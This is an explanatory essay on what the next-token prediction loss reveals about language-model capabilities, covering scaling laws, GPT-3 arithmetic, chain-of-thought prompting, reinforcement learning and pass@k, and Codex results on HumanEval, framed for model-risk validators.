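# What a next-token prediction objective reveals about a language model's capabilities

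## The next-token loss and what a reviewer can read in it

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, developers feed the program a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and adjust the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. Models that began this way now write software, take examinations, plan and argue. The quantity that developers minimise in this stage, the next-token loss, measures only prediction error and doesn't directly measure any of those abilities.

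This matters to anyone who has to judge a model before people use it. Banks employ validators, who are independent of a model's developers, to decide whether the model is fit for its use. Part of their work is the conceptual soundness review, which examines a model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. The review covers the training objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down, because it determines which errors training will reduce. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes key modelling choices in the design under review.

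A language model's first objective fits on one line. People who work with these models disagree about how much that line tells a reviewer.

### Tokens and the loss formula

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of tokens it can use, called its vocabulary. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their 96 gigabytes of web text came to about 23 billion tokens, or roughly four characters per token. Given any stretch of text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one.

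The next-token loss compares those probabilities with what the writer actually wrote. For each position in the text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take its natural logarithm and change the sign. Then average over all positions:

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln q(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and q is the probability the model assigns to that token given all earlier tokens. A lower loss is better, and a model that assigned probability 1 to every token that occurred would have a loss of zero. The loss is in nats because the logarithm is natural.

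Take the sentence "Rain fell overnight" and treat each word as one token. Suppose a model gives the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Minus the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| fell | 0.2 | 1.609 |
| overnight | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Average | | 2.303 |

The loss is 2.303 nats per token. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of one in ten would have the same loss, since −ln(0.1) is 2.303.

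The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose two models each give that token a probability of one half after "Rain fell", but one puts the other half on "heavily" and the other puts it on "elephant". Their losses on that token would be equal. Over many sentences, the first model would have a lower loss, because "heavily" sometimes follows "Rain fell" and "elephant" almost never does.

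Training repeats this calculation over many batches of text. For each batch, software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Kaplan and colleagues usually used batches of about half a million tokens and 250,000 such steps, or about 130 billion predictions per model. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next. Nobody marks which tokens test grammar, knowledge of geography or arithmetic either, and all tokens count equally in the average.

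### Why a perfect model still has a loss

Writers have choices, so even the best possible predictor will often give the next token a probability below 1. If "The coin came up" is followed by "heads" half the time and "tails" the other half in a collection of texts, the best a model can do is give each word a probability of 0.5. Its average loss there is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, however long it trains. A model that gives "heads" 0.7 and "tails" 0.3 has an average loss of 0.780 nats, which is 0.087 higher because its probabilities are wrong.

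The same split holds for all text. Write p for the true probabilities with which human writers continue a passage and q for the model's. Averaged over passages,

L(q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the text, and KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. The equation follows from writing −ln q as −ln p + ln(p/q) and averaging both terms with the weights p. The divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the two terms the irreducible and the reducible loss. The first belongs entirely to the data, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out, and no change to the model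 can touch it.

Anyone with a model and some fresh text can measure the loss on the left side of the equation. The right side is harder because computing the entropy requires the true probabilities of human writing, and nearly every long passage occurs only once, with one continuation. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, conclude that nobody can split the loss on a word into its two parts without asking humans.

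They illustrate this with an old puzzle sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader has no doubt who feared violence, but language models of about 2016 split roughly evenly between the councilmen and the demonstrators. An even split gives a loss of 0.693 nats, all of it error. The perfect model has exactly the same loss on the coin, where all of it is entropy, so a reviewer who sees only the figure 0.693 can't tell which case produced it.

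### The scaling law for loss

Researchers can estimate the floor indirectly by training many models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looking for the level at which the losses flatten out. A formula fitted to such results is called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues published an early one for language models, in which loss falls as a power of model size, so that each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Their formula had no floor, although they noted that the curve would have to flatten somewhere above zero.

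Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one. Their law, fitted to more than 400 training runs, is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They read E as the entropy of natural text. The second term covers the shortfall of a model that has only N parameters, and the third covers the shortfall from training for a limited time on a limited sample. They estimated E at 1.69 nats per token, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. They also used their results to choose the size of a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens.

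The estimate of E depends on how the formula is fitted. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart, refitted the same formula and got an E of 1.82. Members of Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their own fitting software had stopped too early. Putting Chinchilla's size and data into both fitted formulas, with unrounded values, gives the following breakdown in nats per token.

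| Part of Chinchilla's predicted loss | Original fit | Refit of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of text, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Shortfall from limited size | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Shortfall from limited training | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.92 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by less than 3 percent. The distance from perfect prediction, which is the sum of the two shortfalls, is 0.23 in one column and 0.16 in the other.

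More recent work leaves the floor about as uncertain. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured open models on web pages collected in August 2026. They reported loss per byte of text, because loss per token depends on how a model splits text into tokens. The best model they tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, scored 0.334 nats per byte. Their best estimate of the floor was 0.317, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334, the model's own loss. The model's remaining error might therefore be anywhere from about zero to more than a fifth of its loss, with a best estimate of about a twentieth.

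The total loss is easier to forecast than to divide into parts. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of a family of open research models, describes a forecast that the developers registered before training their largest model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. The forecast came within 0.2 percent of the final loss and was based on smaller runs that used 300 times less compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training.

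Results like that require care. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found a usable law in models of only 4 to 34 million parameters, but they had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each scale to get an accurate one. With four combinations, they could see no law. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and searched for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss far beyond the data differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor optimisation of the standard fit, and part from real ambiguity in the data.

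Forecasts of the loss can be close even when estimates of compute disagree widely, because the curve is nearly flat at large scale and a small difference in loss corresponds to a very large difference in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the errors of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula grew as it was extrapolated across a wider gap in compute. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) reports that at very large scales the loss falls more slowly than the usual law predicts. All of these forecasts are of loss, and predicting scores on tests of ability requires separate laws.

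### One digit in 100,000 tokens

Suppose that one token in every 100,000 is a digit that the model could work out from the text before it, such as the last digit of a sum. At present the model cannot do the sum and spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits. Its loss on that token is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. If it learns to do the sum and gives the right digit a probability of 1, the loss there drops to zero. The average over all tokens drops by

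2.303 / 100,000 ≈ 0.000023 nats

That is roughly a thousandth of one percent of a typical loss of 2. The refitted law predicts the same improvement from making Chinchilla less than a tenth of one percent larger. Marin's forecast was good, but its margin was more than a hundred times wider than this improvement. If one model could add and another could not, a reviewer could not tell from their losses which was which.

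The training objective favours learning to add. Guessing among ten digits gives a higher loss than the average token does, so getting the digit right is one way to lower the loss. But the loss at the end of training does not show whether the model learned to add.

Arora and Goyal argue that small changes in loss matter. They say that most of the loss is entropy and that the remainder, which falls by about half when developers increase both parameters and data tenfold, contains all of a model's misunderstandings. A small change in the total loss can therefore be a large reduction in error. Common skills also have a visible effect on the loss. If one token in a hundred depended on resolving an ambiguous pronoun like the one in the councilmen example, splitting the probability evenly between the two readings would add 0.007 nats to the average loss, three hundred times as much as the digit adds.

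Their argument gives good reason to treat a falling loss as a sign of broad improvement. It assumes, as they state openly, that a model's average error on comprehension questions closely tracks its excess loss. Even if that is true, the link is between two averages, so a reviewer can learn little from it about one rare skill. On the lower of the two estimates above, Chinchilla is about 0.16 nats from perfect prediction, which leaves room for some 6,800 separate gaps the size of the missing digit.

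The loss would establish what a model can do only if it reached its lowest possible value. A model with that loss would have no divergence from human writers at any position, including at rare digits. But nobody could confirm that a model had reached that value, because it is unknown.

### A credit scorecard with the same loss

Bank validators already know this loss from credit scorecards. A scorecard is a statistical model that uses facts about a loan applicant, such as income and past arrears, to estimate the probability p that the applicant will default. Developers can fit it by minimising the log loss, which is −ln p for each borrower who defaulted and −ln(1 − p) for each who repaid. If the scorecard gives a borrower a 5 percent chance of default, the loss is 3.00 nats if the borrower defaults and 0.05 nats if the borrower repays.

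This is the next-token loss with a vocabulary of two. It splits in the same way, into an entropy that arises because applicants with identical recorded data can have different outcomes, and a divergence that better modelling could remove. Yet a validator can learn nearly everything about the kinds of thing a scorecard can do by reading its specification. The scorecard returns a number between zero and one. That number may be inaccurate or unfair, and the bank may misuse it, but more training will not enable the scorecard to perform a different kind of task, such as drafting a contract.

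To generate text, software draws one token from a language model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps to produce a passage of any length. With Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary, the number of possible 1,024-token passages has more than 4,800 digits. These passages include proofs, working programs, travel plans and sales pitches. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that people can express and evaluate the vast majority of reasoning tasks in language. A system that outputs text can therefore attempt any task whose answer someone could write down, though it may not succeed.

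A scorecard and a language model can share the same loss, but their data differ as much as their range of outputs. A scorecard learns from a table of past loans. For Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues drew 45 percent of the training text from one large web collection and 10 percent from another, 30 percent from books, 10 percent from news, 4 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub and 1 percent from Wikipedia. Four percent of 1.4 trillion tokens is 56 billion tokens of code. A reviewer with that list could have guessed that the model would write something resembling a program. The reviewer could not have guessed this from the loss formula, which would be the same for a model trained only on cookery books.

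### Pretraining and the objectives that follow

In pretraining, developers minimise the next-token loss on a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Marin's Delphi models are not trained beyond this stage. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer it or add four more questions, as in an exam paper.

Most models that the public uses have also gone through post-training. In one common step, developers collect examples of good responses and train the model to imitate them. The loss formula usually stays the same, but the training text changes, so the model should now match the probabilities of the chosen examples rather than those of writing in general.

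Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The model writes a complete response, a scoring procedure gives that response a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from human preferences, often by way of a second model that predicts them, or from an automatic check on whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. Training pushes up the quantity

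J = average of r(x, y)

where x is a task, y is a response that the model itself wrote, and r is the score. No human text serves as the target here, and the entropy of human writing sets no limit. A response unlike anything a person has written can get full marks.

Developers train current models by reinforcement learning as well as by prediction, so the next-token loss is only the first of their objectives. A reviewer needs to see the tasks and scoring rules for the later ones, because these can give a rare skill much more weight than it had in pretraining. In pretraining, the digit at the end of a sum accounted for 0.000023 nats of the average loss. If the task is to do the sum, and a correct answer scores 1 and any other scores 0, the whole score depends on that digit.

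## Arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3 and later models

In 2020 OpenAI trained eight language models of similar design, ranging from 125 million parameters to 175 billion for the largest, GPT-3. All eight learned by next-token prediction alone, and nobody set out to teach them arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports every model's scores on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, which show at what size the ability appeared.

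### Addition by model size

For each kind of problem, the researchers drew 2,000 random examples, phrased them as questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" and accepted only the exact answer. In the main condition, they put fifty solved problems before each question. These were part of the prompt, and the model's parameters did not change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
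|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

GPT-3 also answered 98.9 percent of two-digit subtractions and 94.2 percent of three-digit ones correctly. It did much worse with longer numbers, getting about 25 percent right with four digits and 10 percent with five.

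The next-token objective rewards correct sums, but a reviewer in 2020 could not have predicted from it, or from the loss curve, how large a model would have to be to start getting them right. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the largest GPT-3 model's loss should have been about 18 percent lower than that of the 13-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 percent to 80 percent between the two models. Part of that jump may come from the scoring, which gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

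The scores also depended on how many solved examples the prompt included. The 13-billion-parameter model got 15.4 percent of two-digit additions right with no examples, 73.0 percent with one, and 55.5 percent with fifty. A tester who gave it no examples would have concluded that it could hardly add. Elicitation means finding the prompt, tools or further training that make a model show an ability it already has.

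### Memory or calculation

The sums used to test GPT-3 might have appeared in its training text. To check, the researchers searched that text for each of their three-digit test problems, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. If the sample is typical, the text contained about 8,500 of the million possible sums of two numbers below 1,000, far too few to explain a score of 80 percent. Many wrong answers also looked like calculation mistakes, such as failing to carry a one.

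The check covered only three-digit problems and would have missed sums in tables or in other wording. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, few enough for a large model to memorize, so the perfect score on two-digit addition is weaker evidence of calculation than the lower score on three-digit addition.

Later tests suggest that GPT-3 also used memory. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321, a sum that probably appears on many web pages. When the researchers removed the last digit of the second number, GPT-3 still answered 99999999 instead of 21111110. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, cites work by Razeghi and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on arithmetic rose with the frequency of the numbers in its training text. The survey also attributes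 arithmetic errors to the vocabulary, which splits long numbers at unpredictable places. A reviewer could have inspected this design choice, but it is not part of the loss formula.

Researchers have since looked inside smaller models. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how Google's Gemma-2-2b adds two numbers of up to nine digits. The paper chose arithmetic because a model that does it well was expected to learn general rules, but it found that Gemma-2-2b had not. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) says that models instead use "a bag of heuristics". Each heuristic recognises some pattern in the numbers, for instance that the result must fall in a certain range, and makes the matching answers more likely. Enough heuristics together give the right answer to many sums that were not in the model's training data, so the model is doing more than looking up memorised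 answers, though less reliably than the method taught in schools.

### Prompts that ask for intermediate steps

GPT-3's direct answers to longer problems stayed poor. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems that take several steps, even the largest models of early 2022 got fewer than one in five right. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the prompt. They gave each model eight solved problems, as before, but included the reasoning before each answer. The models then wrote out their own reasoning. The table shows some of the resulting GSM8K scores, in percent. LaMDA and PaLM are Google's models, and the GPT models are OpenAI's. Wei and colleagues inferred the sizes of the GPT models.

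| Model | Parameters | Examples with answers only | Examples with worked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

PaLM's score more than tripled with no change to its weights. It passed the previous best result of 55 percent, which came from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems, with a second model checking its answers. The smaller models scored lower with the prompt because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. A developer who tested it on an 8-billion-parameter model would have had good reason to abandon it.

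The gain was largest on problems that needed several steps. PaLM scored 94.1 percent with either prompt on a set of one-step problems, while its score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, rose from 42.2 to 94.7 percent.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer at once, it must fit the whole solution into that amount. Writing out steps gives it more computation for each step and keeps the intermediate results in the text, where it can use them. Wei and colleagues tested parts of this explanation on LaMDA. When the prompt made the model write a row of dots before its answer, which added tokens but no reasoning, it scored 6.4 percent, about the same as with no steps. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1 percent. The benefit of writing steps therefore depended on their content and on their coming before the answer.

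Researchers read LaMDA's reasoning for 50 correct and 50 wrong answers. Of the correct answers, 48 had sound derivations and two were right by luck. Just under half of the wrong answers came from reasoning that was nearly right, with an arithmetic error or one missing step.

The examples were not necessary. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's text-davinci-002 questions without examples and began each answer with "Let's think step by step". After the model had written out its reasoning, they prompted it again for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K. The added sentence did not improve accuracy on commonsense questions.

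OpenAI had put text-davinci-002 through post-training, so those figures do not show what prediction alone had taught it. The results for PaLM are better evidence. On GSM8K, it scored 12.5 percent when asked directly and 43.0 percent with the added sentence. When Kojima and colleagues had it write many solutions and took the most common answer, it scored 70.1 percent. PaLM already had the ability to solve most of these problems, but a test of direct answers alone would have missed most of that ability.

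No test of a model can rule out that a better prompt exists. For example, Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items by writing out the steps. Two of them could not write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

### Whether good prediction requires a model of the source

Some researchers think these abilities could have been predicted from the objective. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. He argued that people produce text because they have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a program that predicts the text well enough must have learned something about these. Applied to arithmetic, the argument is that a model can store only so many sums,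 and beyond that limit it has to add the numbers to predict the digits after "556 plus 497 is".

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that next-token prediction keeps rewarding improvement even after a model surpasses the people who wrote the text. For example, a web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right sees the product first and must factor it to predict what follows, which is far harder. Similarly, the writer of a scientific paper's results section already had the results, while the model has to guess them. Predicting which mistake a person will make is also harder than making it, because it requires knowledge of how that person thinks.

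Readers of the post accepted that being as clever as a human is not enough to do the task perfectly. They objected that this doesn't show what a given model will learn from the task, though the title makes a claim about the models. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT will not factor products of large primes, even though training rewards that ability as surely as it rewards addition, which models have learned.

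Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same objective, arguing that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given. They define meaning as the relation between linguistic form and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate, and text contains only the form.

Their best-known illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable carrying messages between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the other person reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are.

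Bender and Koller also predicted that no model trained purely on text could correctly complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had produced nonsense when they gave it that prompt. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in the same year, answered every two-digit addition in its test correctly.

That result refutes the forecast but leaves part of the theory intact. Bender and Koller concede that some text carries evidence about its own meaning, such as computer code accompanied by tests that specify what it should return. A sum with its answer is also text of this kind, so arithmetic may be unusually easy to learn from form. Their definition of meaning also involves intentions, which benchmark scores don't measure. But someone deciding whether to use a model for calculations needs to know whether its answers are right, and Bender and Koller's argument led them to underestimate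 how well models would do at this.

Sutskever's argument leads to the opposite error, which is to overestimate what the model has learned. One simple rule gives the correct sum for numbers of any length. A model that had learned this rule would not do three-digit sums well and five-digit sums badly, and its accuracy would not depend on how often particular numbers appear on the web. GPT-3 learned enough to lower its loss on the sums that people tend to write. The argument holds for a perfect predictor, but Sutskever's phrase "well enough" doesn't specify how close to perfect a model must be before a given ability appears. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever said that models generalise dramatically worse than people.

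Calling a model "just" a next-token predictor doesn't help. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, point out that people who do this seldom specify which capacity the model is supposed to lack. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares the objective to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction and produced brains that can do algebra without thinking about reproduction. The essay describes how Anthropic researchers traced the way Claude, the company's model, predicts the end of a line of text. They found that it tracks its position along a curve in six dimensions and compares positions by rotating the curve. Nobody could have inferred that mechanism from the loss formula. The comparison with evolution gives equally good reason to avoid inferring either a model's limits or its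 abilities from the objective.

### Two theorems about next-token training

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn, from text that contains worked steps, to approximate any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The predictor only takes weighted sums of its inputs.

Any computation can be broken into a chain of small operations. For example, whether a string of 100 zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones depends on every digit, and changing any digit reverses the answer, so the direct answer is very hard to learn from examples. If the examples also include a running answer after each digit, each new entry depends only on the previous entry and one digit, which a predictor can learn easily. The trained model then generates the steps in order until it reaches the final answer.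 Malach measures the difficulty of a function by how many intermediate tokens it needs.

This fits what Wei and colleagues saw when they prompted models to write out steps. However, the theorem assumes that the training text shows the steps for the function being learned. To check this assumption, a reviewer would have to know which procedures people have written out on the web, how often, and how correctly.

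Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, dropped the assumption about worked steps and asked how closely a trained model's output resembles its training text. In their setup, a test reads a passage and the next k tokens and returns 1 or 0, for example 1 if the tokens contain a wrong sum. The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on the real ones, averaged over all positions in the text. If the advantage is below some small number ε for every test up to a certain size and running time, the model's output is indistinguishable from the training text to those tests.

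They prove that minimising the next-token loss is enough to produce such a model. The argument runs as follows. Suppose some test has advantage α. Then one can build a better model from the old one by making every continuation that the test flags a little less likely, multiplying its probability by e^(−α) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. Cao and Vempala show that this lowers the loss by at least

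α² / 4k

nats per token. The improved model is only slightly larger than the old one, because all it has to add is a copy of the test and some bookkeeping. So if training a slightly larger model fails to lower the loss by ε²/4k, no test with advantage ε can exist. Nobody needs to know what the tests are. The developer trains one model, then a slightly larger one, and stops when the loss has almost ceased to fall. With a probability of at least 0.9 the first two sizes are enough.

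The theorem shows that if correct derivations fill the training text and a small program can check them, a model that has minimised its loss will also produce correct derivations. This addresses the reasonable worry that a system that predicts only one token ahead could not produce a sound argument a hundred tokens long.

This helps little with a real model. For k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires the loss to level off to within 0.01/400, or 0.000025 nats per token. That is about the same as the gap from the missing digit in 100,000 tokens, and far smaller than the margin of error in any published loss forecast.

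Rare skills are even harder to guarantee. If one token in 100,000 is the last digit of a sum, a test that looks only at that digit has an advantage of at most about 0.00001, because it ignores every other token. To guarantee the skill, ε must be smaller than that. The model size the theorem requires grows with 1/ε⁴, which is then more than 10²⁰, before multiplying by the other terms. The bound is a size that is certain to suffice, but a much smaller model may acquire the skill, as GPT-3 did when it learned to add with 175 billion parameters.

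The proof also concerns recurrent networks, which read text through a fixed working memory, while GPT-3 and most of its successors use a different design. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss available at a given size, and its bound on the model's running time grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala also describe a limit on what prediction can achieve, using the same example as Yudkowsky. If factoring is as hard as cryptographers believe, a model that generates text token by token will fail to complete prompts like "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" once the number is long enough. The factors will appear random to the model, and its loss on them will look like entropy.

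Neither theorem gives the date or model size at which a particular ability appears. A validator who had both theorems in 2020 would have known that nothing in the objective prevented a model from learning arithmetic, and so would have had good reason to test for it at every size.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

Wei and Kojima used prompts to get models to reason. Developers now train models to reason by reinforcement learning, using software to check the final answers. Scores on mathematics have risen steeply as a result. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model something new or makes it do reliably what the base model could already do occasionally.

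The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers estimate this by having the model write n solutions, where n is at least k, and counting the correct ones. If c are correct, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), which is the chance that k solutions picked at random from the n include a correct one. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

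Suppose a base model has a 5 percent chance of solving each problem in a benchmark. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90 percent chance on 60 percent of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54 percent on average, compared with 5 percent for the base model. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 percent of the problems at least once, while the trained model solves 60 percent.

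Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions did better when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. The base models also already gave a reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained models wrote. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and that it can narrow the range of problems the model can solve. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did widen that range.

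One reply is that a model given many attempts can guess the right answer. Answers in the AIME, an American school competition often used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1,024 of 64 percent. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by reading a sample of the base models' solutions to hard questions, and they found at least one valid derivation for most of the questions. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if the answer was correct and another model judged the reasoning correct too. By that count, the trained model they examined stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems even at large k.

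Another reply is that the training was too short. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual and on a wider range of tasks. Their model solved some kinds of puzzle that the starting model never solved, even with the largest number of attempts they tested. It gained least where the starting model was already strong. But the starting model had already learned to imitate a stronger reasoning model's solutions, so the comparison is not with a base model fresh from pretraining.

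The two sides also mean different things by ability. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability above zero, so it will solve almost any problem if k, the number of attempts, is large enough. Few people would say a model can do a problem if its chance of success is one in a million per attempt. A success rate of one in a hundred is useful when software can recognise a correct answer, as with a program that must pass a set of tests, because the user can run the model several hundred times and keep what works, but it is useless when nobody can tell the right answer from the wrong ones. Kojima and colleagues' majority vote needed the right answer to be the most common one.

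The finding of Yue and colleagues is useful to reviewers whichever side is right about the longer runs. If a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, later training may well make solving it routine. Repeated sampling of the base model therefore gives reviewers a warning that they would miss if they relied on a single attempt or the next-token loss.

In 2023 *Language Model Behavior* reported that models of this kind solved fewer than 10 percent of competition mathematics problems, even after training on them. By late 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems, in some cases with proofs that software had checked line by line. These systems were trained on other objectives after next-token prediction, so their proofs do not show what prediction alone could have achieved. Repeated sampling could in principle determine whether a base model could already produce such a proof,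 but a proof of many thousands of tokens would take more attempts than any computer could make.

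## Coding, from short Python functions to software exploits

Soon after training GPT-3, OpenAI's researchers found that it could write simple Python programs from English descriptions, although they had not trained it to write code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models on a large collection of programs, still with the next-token loss, and called the new models Codex.

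### HumanEval

The researchers first needed a way to score programs. Earlier work had often measured how closely a program's text matched a reference solution, but two programs can look different and do the same job. Codex's wrong answers often resembled the reference solution about as closely as its right ones did. Next-token loss has a similar weakness as a guide to whether code works, because it also measures agreement with what a person wrote.

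Chen and colleagues tested model-written code by running it. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 problems. For each one, the model gets the name and inputs of a Python function and a short description of what it should do, then writes the rest. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's automatic tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The researchers wrote the problems by hand because GitHub, the source of their training code, already contained solutions to many published problems. OpenAI later used HumanEval to forecast GPT-4's coding ability before that model finished training.

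The problems vary widely in difficulty. The largest Codex model had a 90 percent chance per attempt of writing a function that adds one to every number in a list. Its chance was 17 percent when the function had to add up the odd numbers in even positions, and half a percent when it had to undo a simple scrambling of a string. A half-percent chance per attempt gives a 39 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

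### New training text under the same loss

Codex was trained for 100 billion tokens on 159 gigabytes of Python, filtered from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The table compares its results with those of GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two openly available models whose general training text included 8 percent GitHub code. The last two columns give the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | One attempt | 100 attempts |
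|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.7 billion | General | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | General, 8 percent code | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | General, 8 percent code | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex | 85 million | Python | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Codex | 300 million | Python | 13.2 | 36.3 |
| Codex | 12 billion | Python | 28.8 | 72.3 |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | Python, then solved problems | 37.7 | 77.5 |

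A 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of the problems in one attempt, while the Codex model of the same size solved 28.8 percent. The Codex model had also had more training, but training on code was enough by itself. When Chen and colleagues trained on code from scratch, the final result was as good as when they started from GPT-3. They had expected starting from GPT-3 to help, since the problem descriptions are in English, but it only made training faster.

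GPT-Neo and GPT-J are weaker evidence because other people built them and the rest of their training text differed too. Still, a small share of code in the training text seems to have helped a lot. GPT models of GPT-Neo's size got almost nothing right, while GPT-Neo did about as well as a Codex model with a thirtieth of its parameters.

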